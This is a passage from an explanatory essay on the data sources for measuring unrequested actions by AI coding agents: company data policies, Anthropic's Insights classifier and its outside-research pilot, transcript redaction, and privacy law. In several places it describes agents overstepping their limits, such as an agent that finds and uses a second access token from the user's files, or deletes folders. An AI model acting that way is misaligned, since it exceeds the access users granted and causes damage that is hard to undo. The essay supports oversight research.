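OpenAI has historically drawn a similar line, training on consumers' conversations unless they opted out and excluding business and API customers by default.

These rules are mainly about training, but they can also limit research. When Anthropic gave outside researchers access to an analysis of Claude Code sessions in 2026, it sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Some business customers arrange for Anthropic to keep no data at all, so it has no stored sessions from them to analyze, although they may still have their own logs.

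According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may analyze conversations flagged for safety review, and train models for its safety team on them, even if the user hasn't allowed training. Flagged sessions are therefore more likely to remain available than ordinary ones. The data Anthropic uses to improve its models leaves out raw content from connected services, such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation, so a transcript could show that the agent searched a user's documents but not which private files it found.

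GitHub's rule took effect on 24 April 2026. GitHub lists "outputs accepted or modified by you" among the data it may collect but doesn't name rejected outputs, which may fall under a broader item on the list, interactions with Copilot's features. If they don't, GitHub would be collecting edits that people kept without matching examples of edits they refused. The rule also lets GitHub use code from private repositories while someone is working on it with Copilot, but not the stored contents of those repositories. This gives GitHub access to a kind of work that public datasets lack.

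In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on customers' data when Privacy Mode is on. It also describes agreements under which model providers don't store that data, except for conversations that trigger abuse detectors. When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store and train on prompts, code and "editor actions", according to wording from September 2026 archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Editor actions could include keeping or undoing an edit. The user reactions used to train Cursor's Composer model presumably come from people with Privacy Mode off.

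The largest group missing from the data is people working under business accounts. Their agents are more likely to have access to production systems and customer records, so an unrequested action could do more damage. But their employers may restrict what the agent can do, and colleagues may have written detailed project instructions. It's hard to guess whether unrequested actions are more or less common in these sessions.

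A simple calculation shows how much the missing sessions matter. Let $s$ be the share of sessions a company can study and $x$ the share of those that contain an unrequested action. The share $y$ across all sessions must then satisfy

$$s x \le y \le s x + (1 - s)$$

If the company can study 40% of sessions and finds an unrequested action in 2% of them, the rate across all sessions is somewhere between 0.8% and 60.8%. The upper limit is implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing sessions. If their rate is between half and twice the observed 2%, the overall rate is between 1.4% and 3.2%. Collecting more consumer sessions would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range much.

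GitHub has partly filled the gap by training on interactions from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and says it will add interactions from its own staff. These are professional programmers working on large shared projects, but they may know the tool unusually well, and many other companies' rules will differ from Microsoft's.

Voluntary feedback is another source. When a Claude Code user sends a report with the `/feedback` command, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years. Claude Code may also ask after a satisfaction survey whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months but can't use it for training. These transcripts can contain the request, the action and the complaint, so they are good for finding examples of problems. Researchers can't use them to measure how common a problem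 is, because people who send a report probably had a worse or more unusual session than most.

### How a model turns transcripts into categories

Anthropic's researchers can also study conversations without reading them, using a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the tool works.

The tool draws a sample of conversations, and Claude reads each one and answers a fixed list of questions written by the researchers, such as what the user is working on or whether the assistant pushes back. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions, and it can also calculate some facts directly, such as the number of messages from the user. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers using a standard clustering method, and Claude writes a name and description for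 each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

Anthropic used a privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, far more people than the public transcripts cover. But when a count looks odd, nobody can open the conversations behind it to see what happened.

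Suppose, for example, that 2% of 250,000 sessions contain an unrequested action, and that the model correctly flags 80% of those sessions but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 4,000 sessions correctly and 12,250 incorrectly, so about three-quarters of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. The researcher would see a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true one. A researcher who read 50 of the flagged sessions would discover the problem within a day.

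Anthropic warns that if a question asks what the agent did wrong and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in every conversation. The instructions for naming groups also favor clear descriptions of harm, so the labels can sound worse than most of the conversations in the group. For example, a group called "agent ignores user's limits" might consist mostly of replies that were longer than requested.

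Anthropic's earlier validation doesn't show how accurate such a label would be, because it covered only questions about a conversation's topic. About 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group, but Anthropic says not to cite that figure for questions about the model's behavior. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains.

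A question about unrequested actions would need a fixed set of answers, including "none" and "unclear". Separate questions about the request, the action and the user's reaction would also help, because a single question such as "did the agent overreach?" would leave Claude to decide whether a file of extra tests counts as overreach.

Rare events are another problem. In the study by Tang and colleagues, only 11 of 16,118 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. Insights might drop a group that small or merge it with a larger one. A researcher could sometimes still recover a missing count by subtraction. If a question has three answers and the published shares for two add up to 99%, the third must account for 1%. But that would show only the group's size, not what the agents had done. The most serious unrequested actions are therefore among the hardest to study with this method.

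### What outside researchers could do in Anthropic's pilot

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies and Anthropic ran them through Insights. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude's chat service, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code. All the conversations came from consumer accounts in April and May 2026.

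The research teams couldn't run the tool themselves. Each submitted its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the tool could handle. The teams then tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on its own data and checked every description before sharing it. It removed or edited 1.8% of METR's groups of conversations, which accounted for 2.96% of the conversations. The percentages for the other two studies were somewhat higher, but below 5%.

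Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that could help people violate its policies. The researchers were free to publish unflattering results. But Anthropic chose the three partner groups, all of which it already had relationships with, paid for the runs, and made the final decision on what data to share. The partners can vouch for their questions and conclusions, but they have to trust Anthropic on how it drew the sample and what it removed.

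Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports the Stanford group's early finding that over half of conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The person set the direction in nearly three-quarters. Friction was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify their requests. This is consistent with SWE-chat, where much of the pushback seemed to be routine direction.

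The Oxford group found that users' feelings were linked to Claude's behavior. For example, users were more likely to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. The link doesn't show which came first, and Claude judged both the users' feelings and its own behavior.

METR's early results, which Anthropic summarized before METR had finished its analysis, suggest that newer models save users more time. The published results don't include how often users refused actions or how often Claude Code did something unrequested. The METR sample could be a useful baseline for a study of either, since it predates the change that made auto mode the default for many users.

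METR also checked Claude's judgments without reading private conversations. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. A study of unrequested actions could run a similar check using public transcripts that people have already labeled. SWE-chat would suit this better than WildChat, which consists of chats and skews towards casual and creative use. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

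Anthropic also had specialists at Imperial College London test the results for privacy by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups. They were given $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more. They couldn't identify anyone, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained phrases specific to that tool. The test supports the claim that the results protect users, but it wasn't designed to show whether the descriptions are accurate.

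In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will make small groups, including those about rare and serious actions, even harder to see. Each study also draws a new random sample, partly to make it harder to identify someone by combining studies. Outside researchers therefore can't follow the same users over time, which would be the best way to tell whether refusals fell because the agent improved or because the mix of users changed.

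The program may be hard to scale up. Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. Its own staff refine their questions over many weeks, but outside groups couldn't do this because each new version would have needed another privacy review.

### What public transcripts leave out

Credentials and personal data must be removed from a transcript before it is made public. Software usually finds credentials by their form. Many access keys are easy to detect because they start with the same few letters and have a fixed length. A password that is an ordinary word is much harder to find, and so is a customer's name in a test file. When users agree to share transcripts after a survey, Anthropic removes known patterns for keys and tokens but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. A public dataset prepared this way would still contain a lot of sensitive material.

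Removing more text can also remove the evidence of an unrequested action. For example, suppose a user gives an agent an access token for a test server. The token doesn't work, so the agent searches the user's files, finds a second token and uses that one. If the redaction software replaces both tokens with the word "removed", the record will look as if the agent used the token it was given. Replacing them with "token 1" and "token 2" would protect the user equally well and still show that the tokens were different.

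File paths and names cause similar problems. A reader who sees that an agent deleted a folder may need the path to know whether the folder was inside the project. Someone preparing a dataset can replace the username in the path and leave the rest.

The larger problem is that some kinds of developers are missing from the data. SWE-chat's users are early adopters, and both SWE-chat and the study by Tang and colleagues use transcripts from public repositories. People working on a client's confidential code normally can't publish their transcripts. They may also limit the agent more tightly, because they could lose the client over a mistake.

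Publishing sessions may also change how people behave. Someone who knows that strangers can read a session may leave out an angry complaint or avoid giving the agent access to anything private. Agents in public sessions would then have fewer chances to read or delete something sensitive. This is speculative, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying rates from public transcripts to private work.

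Consumer sessions held by AI companies are less affected by this, since most users don't expect anyone else to read them. Comparing the two sources on a shared measure, such as the interruption rate, gives a rough idea of how unusual the volunteers are. Those rates were broadly similar for Claude Code, which is mildly reassuring about interruptions but doesn't show that the volunteers' agents take unrequested actions at a typical rate.

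### Records about individual developers

A log of who approved or refused an agent's actions also records those people's work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, so an account number is personal data if the employer can look up whose it is. An employer that collects these logs needs a legal basis and a specific purpose. If it collects them to check whether an agent oversteps its instructions, it can't automatically use them in performance reviews.

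Some countries add rules for workplaces. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which represent employees, a right of co-determination over technical systems for monitoring staff behavior or performance. German courts apply this to systems capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend it. A German company with a works council would therefore probably need the council's agreement before logging each developer's refusals and prompts.

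AI companies want the data to improve their products. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) names AI development as a "legitimate interest" for users in the UK and the European Economic Area, so GitHub doesn't ask for consent first but has to weigh its interest against users' rights. Users can object, and they can ask to see or delete their data. If they opt out of training, GitHub stops collecting their data for that purpose from then on. People who object may be more cautious than average about AI tools, so losing their sessions could make users seem more willing to approve an agent's actions than they really are.

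Anonymous data would avoid most of these legal limits, but removing names isn't enough to make data anonymous. Anthropic's privacy tests used three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. The data shouldn't contain a combination of details unique to one person, and no one should be able to match it with other information about a person or use it to draw specific conclusions about them.

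A detailed decision log could easily fail the second test. Suppose a company publishes a log with random user numbers and exact times, including those of Claude Code's commits. If the project is public, its Git history will show the same commit times alongside the authors' names. Matching the two would reveal who had refused which actions. Rounding the times to the nearest day would make this harder, but researchers would then struggle to connect a refusal with the turn in which it happened.

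The Copilot traces raise a milder version of the problem. Liu and colleagues describe their identifiers as anonymized, but these still link all of a user's sessions during the week. Researchers can use the links to group people by how they use the agent, for example, but a long series of precise times might be unique to one person. The planned public release may need to be less detailed than the version the researchers used.

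Individual records can also become less accurate once developers know about them. Developers may approve actions they would rather refuse, then undo them by hand, if their manager takes frequent refusals as resistance to new tools, or refuse harmless actions if the manager takes refusals as evidence of careful review. Either way, the refusal rate would change even though the agent had not. Reporting results only for teams would reduce this pressure, as long as developers believe nobody looks at individual figures.
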